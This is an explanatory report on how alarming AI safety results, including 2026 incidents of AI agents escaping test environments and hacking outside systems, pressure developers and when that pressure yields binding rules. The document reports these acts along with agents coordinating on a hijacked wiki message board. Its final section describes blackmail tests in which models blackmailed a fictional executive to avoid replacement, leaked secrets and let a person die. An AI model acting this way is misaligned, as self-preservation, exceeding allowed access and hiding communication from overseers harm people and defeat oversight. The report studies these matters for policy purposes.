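# How alarming AI safety results create pressure on AI companies, and when that pressure produces binding standards

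## From an alarming result to a rule: the steps and the people involved

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, as do governments and independent researchers. In some tests, a model gives real help towards making a weapon, deceives the people supervising it, or gets out of its test environment and into somebody else's computers. When such results become known, the public, researchers, employees, investors and lawmakers press the developers to adopt safety standards. Since 2023 that pressure has produced many promises and a few laws.

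The pressure was probably stronger in September 2026 than at any time before. Over the summer, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of their testing environments in July. They compromised Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and data for other developers, according to International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026). Warnings from current and departing employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind then led the news worldwide for a full week, according to Kahn's *Push for AI regulation mounts* (2026). By 12 September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, were also asking for a slowdown, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

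*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that six companies signed a one-page agreement on safety controls and audits at the White House on 29 September, and that President Trump called it "morally binding". The agreement creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. Even great alarm does not turn into law by itself. A series of people have to act on it, and any of them can let it drop.

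### Developers, demonstrations and incidents

The companies under pressure are the frontier developers, or labs, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. California's lawmakers needed a definition that a court could apply, so *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

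An alarming result is a test finding or a real event that shows a model doing, or able to do, something seriously dangerous. A result that someone produced on purpose, in a test or experiment, is a risk demonstration. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a typical one, in which OpenAI found that versions of its "deep research" model without safeguards were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The finding was about what the model could do for someone who tried to build a weapon, and nobody had built one.

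An incident is an alarming result that happened outside a test, or that spread from a test into real systems. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) includes one from 18 June 2026, when an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal held aggregate data on health spending, and the government said the agent had not reached any personal information.

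In several of the 2026 cases, a demonstration turned into an incident. Models from Google, Meta and Anthropic broke into real organisations while a startup called Irregular was testing their hacking skills. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" that had left its model connected to the internet. ABC News reports that, according to critics of the industry, many such cases show careless security at the companies and can be explained without any theory of machines escaping human control. The critics may well be right about the cause, but a developer that cannot contain a test still has a safety problem.

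Official definitions differ. *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, uses "AI incident" for an actual harm and "AI hazard" for a potential danger, so a demonstration would be evidence of a hazard. California's law is stricter. It recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require that somebody has died or been injured, or that a catastrophic risk has already caused harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, but it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out. A break-in that injures nobody, like the one in Australia, would therefore count only if the model had also deceived its developer and thereby materially raised catastrophic risk.

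### Five steps

When an alarming result leads to a rule, the process usually has five steps. Someone produces the result, someone discloses it, it gains attention, a person or body with leverage makes a demand, and the company or the government responds.

Developers' own safety teams produce many of the alarming results, alongside outside evaluators such as METR, Irregular and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Outsiders sometimes find incidents too. The research lab Transluce reported in September 2026 that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a website of the US Education Department's civil rights office. The process stops at this step if nobody looks for problems or if the people looking can't detect them. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that month, is more capable than its predecessors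 and also harder to monitor. By 27 September investigators were working through "tens of thousands" of possible security incidents, according to Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026). A backlog of that size suggests that much had gone unnoticed at the time.

Developers mostly control disclosure because they hold the records. In May 2026, OpenAI agents hijacked a German website and used it as a message board for one another. OpenAI officials learned of this weeks before the public did and kept it "under wraps", according to a Reuters report that Irwin cites. Google did not confirm that its Gemini model had hacked three companies until *The Wall Street Journal* asked. The public learned of the Australian case from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese after he spoke to Altman by telephone, and Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long. Companies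 can also disregard warnings raised internally. On the day of the White House signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the legislature exempted those reports from the state's public records law. A company can therefore comply fully without the public learning anything about the particular incident.

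Attention depends on journalists, on well-known researchers and politicians, and on what else is happening. On 4 September Irwin judged that people who work on AI safety were in a panic over Hugging Face while the rest of the United States was thinking about data centres and surveillance cameras. Eleven days later, Kahn wrote that AI safety had filled the news for a week. The coverage was triggered by the resignation statement of Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Much more famous people had given similar warnings for years with little effect. Kahn, drawing on a colleague's reporting, attributes the change to coverage of the summer's incidents and people's own experience of using agents, which had made talk of losing control of AI respectable. Anthropic's approaching public share sale also helped.

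This is a journalist's interpretation, written while events were still unfolding, but the dates partly support it. The Hugging Face attack had been public for weeks without setting off anything comparable, so the incident alone was not enough. People seem to have needed an insider to explain what it meant.

Leverage is the ability to impose a consequence that the other side would rather avoid, and most demands come from people who have little of it. After the Hugging Face attack, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Lori Trahan each called for congressional hearings, and twenty members of the House signed a letter asking the Speaker to schedule them. None of the signatories could set the calendar, and a congressional aide told Irwin that the requests had vanished "into the August recess void". Irwin counted about eight remaining working weeks for the Senate in 2026 and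 six for the House, with a budget bill, a war with Iran and the midterm elections competing for that time. Sanders and Casar also announced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, but Irwin did not expect it to advance.

An investigation is a stronger demand because congressional committees can compel documents and testimony. By 10 September, International Business Times was reporting that the Senate was investigating OpenAI. Employees also have leverage because a lab cannot easily replace them. Later that month, OpenAI delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns its own researchers had raised.

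Whoever received the demand decides the last step. A company can pause or delay a model, rewrite its internal rules, let inspectors in, or wait for public attention to fade. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models in September, the day after it disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Amodei promised that independent evaluators would work permanently at Anthropic's offices. Those are real changes, but the companies can reverse them. Even a willing company can't take some steps on its own. Amodei said that certain kinds of coordinated slowdown would need an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

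A government can legislate, use powers it already has, negotiate a voluntary commitment or do nothing. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, at the September signing, the vice president praised the US administration's practice of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Every step in the chain had occurred, but no rule resulted because the government wanted a voluntary response.

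### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Washington had brokered a voluntary agreement before. On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented their pledges under the headings of safety, security and trust. The full text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments:

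1. Test models with internal and external "red teams", people who attack a system to find its faults, for risks such as weapons development, hacking, self-copying and bias.
2. Work toward sharing information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to defeat safeguards.
3. Invest in security against hackers and disloyal insiders, to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
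4. Give outsiders an incentive, such as a bounty, to find and report faults.
5. Develop watermarks or similar means for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images.
6. Report publicly on the abilities, limits and safety tests of each significant new model.
7. Prioritise research on societal risks, including discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as cancer and climate change.

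The items vary a lot in how much they demand. Anyone can check whether a company has published a report on a new model, but "work toward" sharing information is too vague for anyone to say when a company has failed to do it. The last item describes something the signatories were keen to do anyway. The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman argued in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that the wording on bounties was so loose that a scheme excluding many faults in the models themselves arguably complied.

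The scope was also narrow. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to models more powerful than any already released, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. A company behind the leaders could therefore release its most powerful model yet without those commitments applying to it. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), a second round of pledges that September, instead used the most advanced model the same company had already produced as the point of comparison.

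Press coverage on the day, such as AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), mentioned third-party oversight. The text of the commitments provides for outside testers, but it names no overseer and sets no penalty. The administration described the commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies said they intended to keep to them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

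Ten months later, at a summit in Seoul, the governments of Britain and South Korea secured a more demanding text, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen organisations accepted it on 21 May 2024. They included all seven White House companies, xAI, Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, Zhipu.ai of China, and IBM. Four more had joined by the time of METR's survey.

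The signatories reaffirmed all eight White House items, and each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, explain how the company would keep risks below them, and say what it would do if a model crossed one. The signatories also went further than any White House commitment by agreeing, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

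The qualifications are just as important. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". The relevant paragraph describes accountability as internal governance and assigned responsibilities. Companies may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk or expose commercial secrets to a disproportionate degree, and they are to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks. They may also change their approach as the science develops, if they publicly explain why.

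### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a document in which a company sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published its version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR examined, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats. OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. At the "Critical" level, where a model could, for example, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development as well.

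Under a framework, a bad test result is supposed to trigger a consequence that the company chose in advance, without the need for headlines or hearings. Whether it can do so depends on what the company wrote. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, all had provisions on accountability and future updates, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found fuller frameworks at five leading developers but judged that they had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who makes the decision.

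Companies often use the provision on updates. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards. The count alone does not prove bad faith, since a revision may tighten a framework or correct a threshold that new tests have shown to be badly drawn. It does show that the company controls the text. Under California's law, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's permission to make the change.

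## What makes a safety standard binding rather than cosmetic

A safety standard is binding if somebody other than the company can check and enforce it and the company can't drop it at will. It is cosmetic if the company would have behaved the same way without it. A company that controls the text of its framework can drop a rule as soon as it becomes expensive. A standard can also fail because its wording is vague, because nobody outside the company can check it, because breaking it is profitable, or because it restrains one company but not its rivals.

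### Five tests

The table lists five tests based on these weaknesses, each applied to an invented rule about hacking. The weak wordings are written like a voluntary policy, and the strong ones like a law.

| Test | Weak wording | Strong wording |
|---|---|---|
| Is the duty specific? | "We will test our most capable models appropriately for hacking ability." | "Before release, the developer must run the regulator's 100 hacking tests. It must not release a model that succeeds in more than five." |
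| Can outsiders verify it? | "We will keep careful internal records of our tests." | "The regulator chooses an auditor, who may read all the logs and rerun any test." |
| Does a breach cost more than it gains? | "We will treat any lapse as an opportunity to learn." | "A developer that breaks this rule must withdraw the model and pay 3% of its annual turnover." |
| Can the company rewrite it alone? | "We may revise this policy as our understanding develops." | "No change takes effect until the regulator approves it." |
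| Does it cover rivals too? | "This policy applies to our own models." | "This rule applies to every developer that offers a frontier model in the country." |

If a rule requires "appropriate" testing, that can mean whatever testing the company happened to do. If the rule sets a number, an outsider with the results could tell whether the company had broken it. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes a Chinese standard for generative AI under which a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and at most 5% of those it should answer. But a company can meet an exact rule by training a model to pass the known questions, without making it safer anywhere else.

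Verification depends on who picks the auditor, because an auditor who needs the company's contract next year has a reason to be lenient. It also depends on whether the auditor has enough access to rerun tests and see how the model behaves, because logs contain only what the company recorded.

California requires a company that changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons. This does not pass the test on rewriting, because outsiders are told about the change but can't block it. However, if every change needed approval, a slow regulator could keep a badly drawn threshold in force for months. A sensible version would let a company tighten a rule immediately and require approval only for loosening it.

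A rule needs to pass all five tests to be binding. Companies can treat a trivial fine as a fee, even if the rule is specific, verifiable and universal. Even an enormous fine will never be imposed if nobody can inspect the company.

### Decoupling

Even a well-written rule can fail to change daily work. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling in *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt formal policies, departments and procedures partly because outsiders expect them, and that having them brings legitimacy, which brings money and support. But following the formal rules closely often interferes with the work, and close inspection would document the mismatch. Organisations therefore keep the formal structure but loosen its connection to what people do. They leave the work to professionals, keep goals vague, make inspection ceremonial,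 and keep data on results out of view. Hospitals, in one of their examples, try to ignore information on cure rates.

A safety standard can be cosmetic without anyone lying. Staff and outsiders assume in good faith that it works, and they avoid examining it closely. This is easiest where results are hard to judge. Meyer and Rowan observed that a customer or a government can inspect a car and condemn it, but a legal action can't so easily discredit a high school graduate. For now, judging an AI model's safety is more like judging a graduate's education than inspecting a car, although better tests could change that.

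*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a study of ethics staff in technology companies, uses a distinction from the researchers Bromley and Powell between policy-practice decoupling, where people do not follow a policy, and means-ends decoupling, where they follow it but it does little for its stated purpose. The study describes AI ethics as a good candidate for means-ends decoupling, because public demands for transparency have made plain non-compliance look like a moral failure. Means-ends decoupling would occur at a lab that ran every test on its list and published every result, if the tests could not detect the behaviour that mattered.

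Evidence of decoupling in an AI company would come mostly from comparing records:

- **Release decisions.** Managers fixed the launch date before the safety tests finished, and no test result ever moved it.
- **Exceptions.** Managers regularly waived the framework's requirements when a launch was close.
- **Incentives.** Staff lost pay or promotion for a late launch but not for a missed safety check. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers, notes that people responsible for ethics often meet inertia and unclear mandates when performance measures leave ethics out.
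- **Results.** The company published how many tests it had run but not how often its safeguards had failed.
- **Dependence on individuals.** A safety practice stopped when the person who championed it left. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) describes decoupling as a lack of institutional accountability for turning principles into outcomes, a gap that individual employees sometimes fill on their own initiative.

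No single record would settle whether a safety standard is binding. Even a binding standard would never delay a release if the company's models were always safe. OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that its researchers' concerns could change a release, but unless the company's framework required the delay, it isn't evidence that the framework works.

### When breaking a rule pays

The economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated rule-breaking as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in another activity. By this reasoning, a company would break a safety standard if it expected to gain more from breaking it than from complying.

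Let G be the company's gain from breaking a rule, p the chance that the regulator catches and punishes it, F the fine, and L its other losses, such as lawsuits and departing customers. With probability 1 − p the company simply keeps G. With probability p it keeps G but pays F + L. On average it ends up with

(1 − p)G + p(G − F − L) = G − p(F + L).

If obeying the rule brings neither gain nor loss, breaking it pays when

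G > p(F + L).

A worked example needs some assumptions:

- The company's revenue is $20 billion a year, or about $385 million a week.
- Breaking the rule lets it release a model one week earlier.
- The early release adds 5% to that week's revenue at no extra cost, so G is about $19 million.
- L is zero.

If a company gains $19 million by violating a standard, a fine of $1 million, California's maximum for a single violation, would not deter it even if it were certain to pay. The regulator would have to prove twenty separate violations before the fines exceeded the gain. The European Union's maximum fine is on the scale of 3% of turnover, or $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. That fine deters the company once the probability of paying it exceeds about 3%, because $19 million is about 3% of $600 million.

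Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, put Anthropic's annual run rate (its recent pace of sales projected over a year) at nearly $20 billion earlier in 2026. By 31 October it had risen to about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

| | Revenue of $20 billion | Revenue of $81 billion |
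|---|---|---|
| Revenue per week | $385 million | $1.56 billion |
| Gain from one week's earlier release (G) | $19 million | $78 million |
| Fixed fine | $1 million | $1 million |
| Fine of 3% of turnover | $600 million | $2.43 billion |
| Chance of punishment needed for the 3% fine to deter | 3.2% | 3.2% |

A run rate is not actual annual revenue. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter was $16.8 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*. That is about $1.3 billion a week, which would make G about $65 million. On either figure, the fixed fine has become much weaker in under a year, while the percentage fine has kept pace. The percentage fine keeps pace less well if the law bases it on the previous year's turnover. A company whose revenue grew from $20 billion to $81 billion would face a fine of $600 million against a gain of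 $78 million, and the necessary chance of punishment would rise to 13%.

The length of the head start matters even more. If the company gains 13 weeks instead of one, a 3% fine deters only when p is above about 42%. Beyond 31 weeks, the gain exceeds the whole fine, so even certain punishment does not deter. This is why the strong wording in the table also requires the developer to withdraw the model. If withdrawal takes away the entire gain, the company keeps G only when it escapes punishment. Breaking the rule is then profitable only when (1 − p)G > p(F + L), so at p = 1 any fine would deter.

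When a fine is too small to make a company comply, the threat of other losses can. In the $20 billion example, a company certain of being caught would obey a rule with a $1 million fine if it also expected to lose $18 million or more in business. If the chance of being caught were 10%, the other losses would have to be about $191 million. Publicity is therefore part of enforcement, and keeping a penalty confidential makes it much weaker.

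In the formula, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the penalty, but Becker noted a common view among people with judicial experience that the chance matters more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also emphasizes the chance of punishment, using an illustrative calculation for Indian data protection. Complying costs a company 100 million rupees a year, while defecting risks a fine of 2.5 billion and a reputational loss of 1 billion. Compliance is therefore cheaper once the combined chance of a breach and a sanction exceeds 2.9%. The fines are large enough, so deterrence depends mainly on the regulator's ability to detect violations. If the regulator is poorly funded, companies will not comply even under a well-drafted law.

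Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely a frontier AI safety violation is to be detected. The backlog of possible incidents in September 2026 suggests that developers were missing a good deal, and a regulator that relies on their reports would miss it too. Economic models often leave out this problem. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that audits and fines increase spending on safety but lower profits and perhaps slow AI adoption, but it assumes perfect enforcement.

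### Why a rule on one company is unstable

Suppose companies A and B each have a model almost ready, and each can wait a week for safety tests or release early. If only one releases early, it takes $19 million of business from the other. Each early release also costs both companies $5 million on average, because an accident would damage trust in the whole industry. The payoffs, in millions of dollars, are these:

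| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −24, B: +14 |
| A releases early | A: +14, B: −24 | A: −10, B: −10 |

If B waits, A makes $14 million by releasing early and nothing by waiting. If B releases early, A loses $10 million by releasing early too and $24 million by waiting. A therefore does better by releasing early whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release early and lose $10 million each, although they would have preferred the outcome if both had waited.

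If a rule applies only to A and carries an expected penalty of $30 million, such as a 5% chance of a $600 million fine, A waits. Releasing early would lose it $16 million if B waited and $40 million if B also released early, which is more than it would lose by waiting in either case. B still releases early, so A loses $24 million and B gains $14 million. If A had imposed the rule on itself, it could drop the rule and release early, cutting its loss to $10 million. If a government had imposed it, A would have the same reason to lobby for repeal. When the rule covers both companies, both wait and neither loses anything. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a law requiring what it won't do alone.

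Gallagher argues that Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe that this pressure had led the company to make unreasonable judgements. Still, his remark suggests that a company can quietly avoid a rule, without breaking or repealing it, by deciding that its model falls just below the threshold.

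*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) presents a more elaborate model, in which companies that skip precautions develop AI faster but risk a disaster that destroys their winnings. In one case, nobody is checking, the prize is large compared with the cost of safety, and skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast. The companies would then be better off collectively if all were safe once the risk of disaster passed about 33%, but they would choose safety on their own only above about 78%. The paper calls the range between those figures a "dilemma zone". A regulator that is good enough at detecting unsafe work can move companies in this zone to safe development.

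Both models leave out customers who prefer safer products. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* includes them. In that paper, businesses that build on an AI model bear costs when it is unsafe, so the developer can charge more for a safer one. If enough customers pay that premium, A loses less by waiting. The payoff table also covers only two companies. A national law that covered both would leave them exposed to competition from a third in another country, unless it applied to every model sold in the national market.

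### Who should write the technical standards

Someone has to write the 100 hacking tests in the strong rule and set the limit of five successes. At present, companies mostly write their own tests and set their own limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that laws in California and the European Union both refer to frameworks that developers draw up. But the EU's code of practice also sets criteria for what the frameworks contain.

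Gallagher reports that the policy researcher Dean Ball defends this flexibility. Ball thinks the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so California's reluctance to prescribe them is arguably a strength. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) gives an example. Many proposed rules identified advanced models by fixed thresholds. Developers then began producing "reasoning" models, which get much of their ability from a further stage of training. These models were plainly at the frontier, but many of the thresholds would have missed them. Ball also argues that government agencies adopt new technology slowly and that Congress underfunds even work it supports, such as enforcing export controls on AI chips. He adds that a single regulator would give every profession threatened by AI one place to lobby for restrictions.

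Gallagher accepts that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical details, but says that companies then write weak standards. If a law punishes a company for breaking its own framework, the company is safest if its framework promises very little. An audit doesn't fix this, because it can only confirm that the company met its own low standard. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote at the governor's request, recommends combining industry expertise with independent verification. That addresses false claims of compliance, but the standard may still be too low.

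Gallagher's alternative comes from accounting. In the United States, a nonprofit called the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the rules for company accounts under the oversight of a federal regulator, and nobody expects a company to write the rules for its own audit. Even this board is not fully independent of industry. Hadfield and Clark cite research finding that industry groups supply 60 to 65% of the responses to the board's consultations on draft rules.

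Hadfield and Clark want to go further and create a market in regulation. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be among the companies regulated. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed AI rules, while industry lacks the democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. Engineers can set boiler standards alone because everyone agrees that boilers should not explode, but people disagree about what counts as discrimination or an acceptable risk.

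Under their proposal, a government sets the outcome and licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every AI company must hire one of them. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency but not on leniency, because a regulator that misses the government's outcome can lose its licence. In their example, a panel of government-appointed experts would license testing firms that could show with high confidence that a model does not help people outside governments make biological weapons. The firms would choose the methods, and the panel would raise its requirements as the science improved.

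How the government pays these regulators could decide whether the scheme works. Bova and colleagues found that a flat fee fails because a careless regulator collects the same fee at lower cost. With a bounty for each unsafe company caught, a skilled regulator can't recover its costs, because companies behave well under it and it catches nobody. They recommend paying regulators unless the regulators miss unsafe behaviour they should have found. The government would still need its own experts to discover those misses.

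Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might collude with the companies that pay them, and that an industry with two or three developers might not support several regulators. They point to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which faced no formal government oversight, and to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which happened after government inspectors had repeatedly reported that oversight was inadequate.

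Ball adapts the idea by making it optional. Developers could join a licensed private body that publishes standards and audits its members once a year. In return, the law would protect them from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a private body proved negligent, the government could revoke its licence, and every developer the body had certified would lose the protection. Ball intends this to stop companies from choosing the most lenient body.

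The optional design does poorly on the test of covering rivals, because a developer that expects few lawsuits loses little by staying out and avoids the costs that participants bear. Revocation is also harder to threaten when there are few frontier developers, because closing one lax body could remove protection from much of the industry, including companies that had done nothing wrong.

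## How alarming results reach the public, and why some are believed

Fines and bad publicity influence a company only if someone outside it learns what its models did. The public learns of alarming results through the developer's own reports, outside evaluators, academic papers, victims, the press, and legally required reports. Whoever publishes first decides when the result comes out and much of what is disclosed. The route also affects whether people believe the result.

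### Who controls the timing

Developers have the most control over their own reports. When they release a model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the model's abilities and its behaviour in tests. They choose the tests, the wording and the date. They had no comparable routine for reporting incidents until 16 September 2026, when OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set up a voluntary one. Misalignment here means behaviour that the developer did not authorise and would not have wanted.

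Even a detailed report can leave out what an outsider would need to check it. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) describes an agent that took 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that OpenAI did not name. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript and withheld the rest to protect the organisations affected. That is a reasonable motive, but readers still have to trust the company's account of most of what happened.

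Outside evaluators are more independent, although many rely on the developer for access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. METR, by contrast, is investigating Anthropic's other incidents under an agreement with the company. It can read transcripts and question employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and extending it requires Anthropic's consent, which the company says it intends to give.

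Some investigators don't need access to a company's systems. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on the long-dormant German wiki for software developers that the agents had hijacked, and rebuilt the deleted pages from its edit history. They published on 4 September. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers could choose when to publish because the evidence was on the public internet. If the agents had left their messages only on OpenAI's internal systems, nobody outside the company could have found them.

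Academic authors also choose when to publish, and other researchers can repeat their experiments on any model on sale. They need the developer's permission to do this with an unreleased model, and several models in the 2026 incidents were unreleased.

A victim can disclose an incident without the developer's permission but may not know whose model was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into the company's systems. The public learned five days later that the agent was OpenAI's. Other victims do not notice the intrusion. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations in its July report before publishing, and neither had detected it.

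Journalists depend on people willing to talk. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it. OpenAI's own timeline later supported this. Press coverage can also prompt a quick official response to a small case. On 10 August, Australia's ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cybersecurity agency, issued a notice about the case the next day.

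Where reporting is compulsory, the law sets the deadline, but the developer still first judges whether an event meets the legal definition, and the regulator may keep the report confidential. A reporting duty does little if the people who must report don't recognise an incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May to explain how the company's practices fit the laws of California and the European Union, lists investigations of "serious incidents or critical safety incidents" among the evidence the company uses to assess risk (OpenAI, 2026). In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the company's leaders did not grasp what this meant until July.

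### The blackmail tests of 2025

The best-known risk demonstration of 2025 first appeared as a detail in the system card for Claude Opus 4, where Anthropic reported that the model had blackmailed a fictional supervisor to avoid being shut down. Anthropic then ran the experiment on 16 models from several developers and published the results in June 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment*.

Each model played "Alex", an AI agent that read and sent email for an invented company. In the main version, its instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. The emails revealed that the company was changing direction, and that a new executive, Kyle, would replace Alex that afternoon with a system that shared the company's new aims. They also revealed that Kyle was having an affair. Nobody told the model to blackmail him. Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times per model and classified the results using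 another Claude model and some simple text matching.

The researchers then separated the two possible motives. One version kept the threat of replacement but removed the conflict over goals. Another kept the conflict but guaranteed that the model would stay in place, and offered it the chance to leak confidential military blueprints to a rival company. The rates for nine of the models were:

| Model | Blackmail, with both motives | Blackmail, with only the threat of replacement | Leaking, with only the conflict over goals |
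|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When the researchers removed both motives, no model blackmailed anyone, and one model leaked a document once in a hundred runs. An explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. In another scenario, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", a model could cancel an emergency alert and leave Kyle to die. Most of the models in that test cancelled it at least sometimes.

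News coverage led with the highest figure. Nolan (2025) put it in the headline, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*. FOX 29's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds* was more alarming and quoted Elon Musk's reaction, "Yikes", though it also told readers that the extreme scenarios were fictional. The Jerusalem Post later wrote that Claude Opus 4 had misbehaved in as many as 96% of "tested scenarios", when it had done so in 96 of 100 runs of a single scenario.

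That difference matters because the scenario was contrived. Anthropic explained how it had closed off the alternatives to blackmail. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. The researchers also repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. An employer can't use the resulting rate to estimate how often an AI agent would blackmail its staff.

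Anthropic replied that it was looking for early warnings, and that forcing a choice between harm and failure made models easier to compare. It added that the prompts, tuned only on its own models, also produced the behaviour in rivals' models. This is good evidence that the behaviour was not specific to Claude. The control runs are also convincing, because they show that the models were reacting to the threat and the conflict, not simply to finding a secret.

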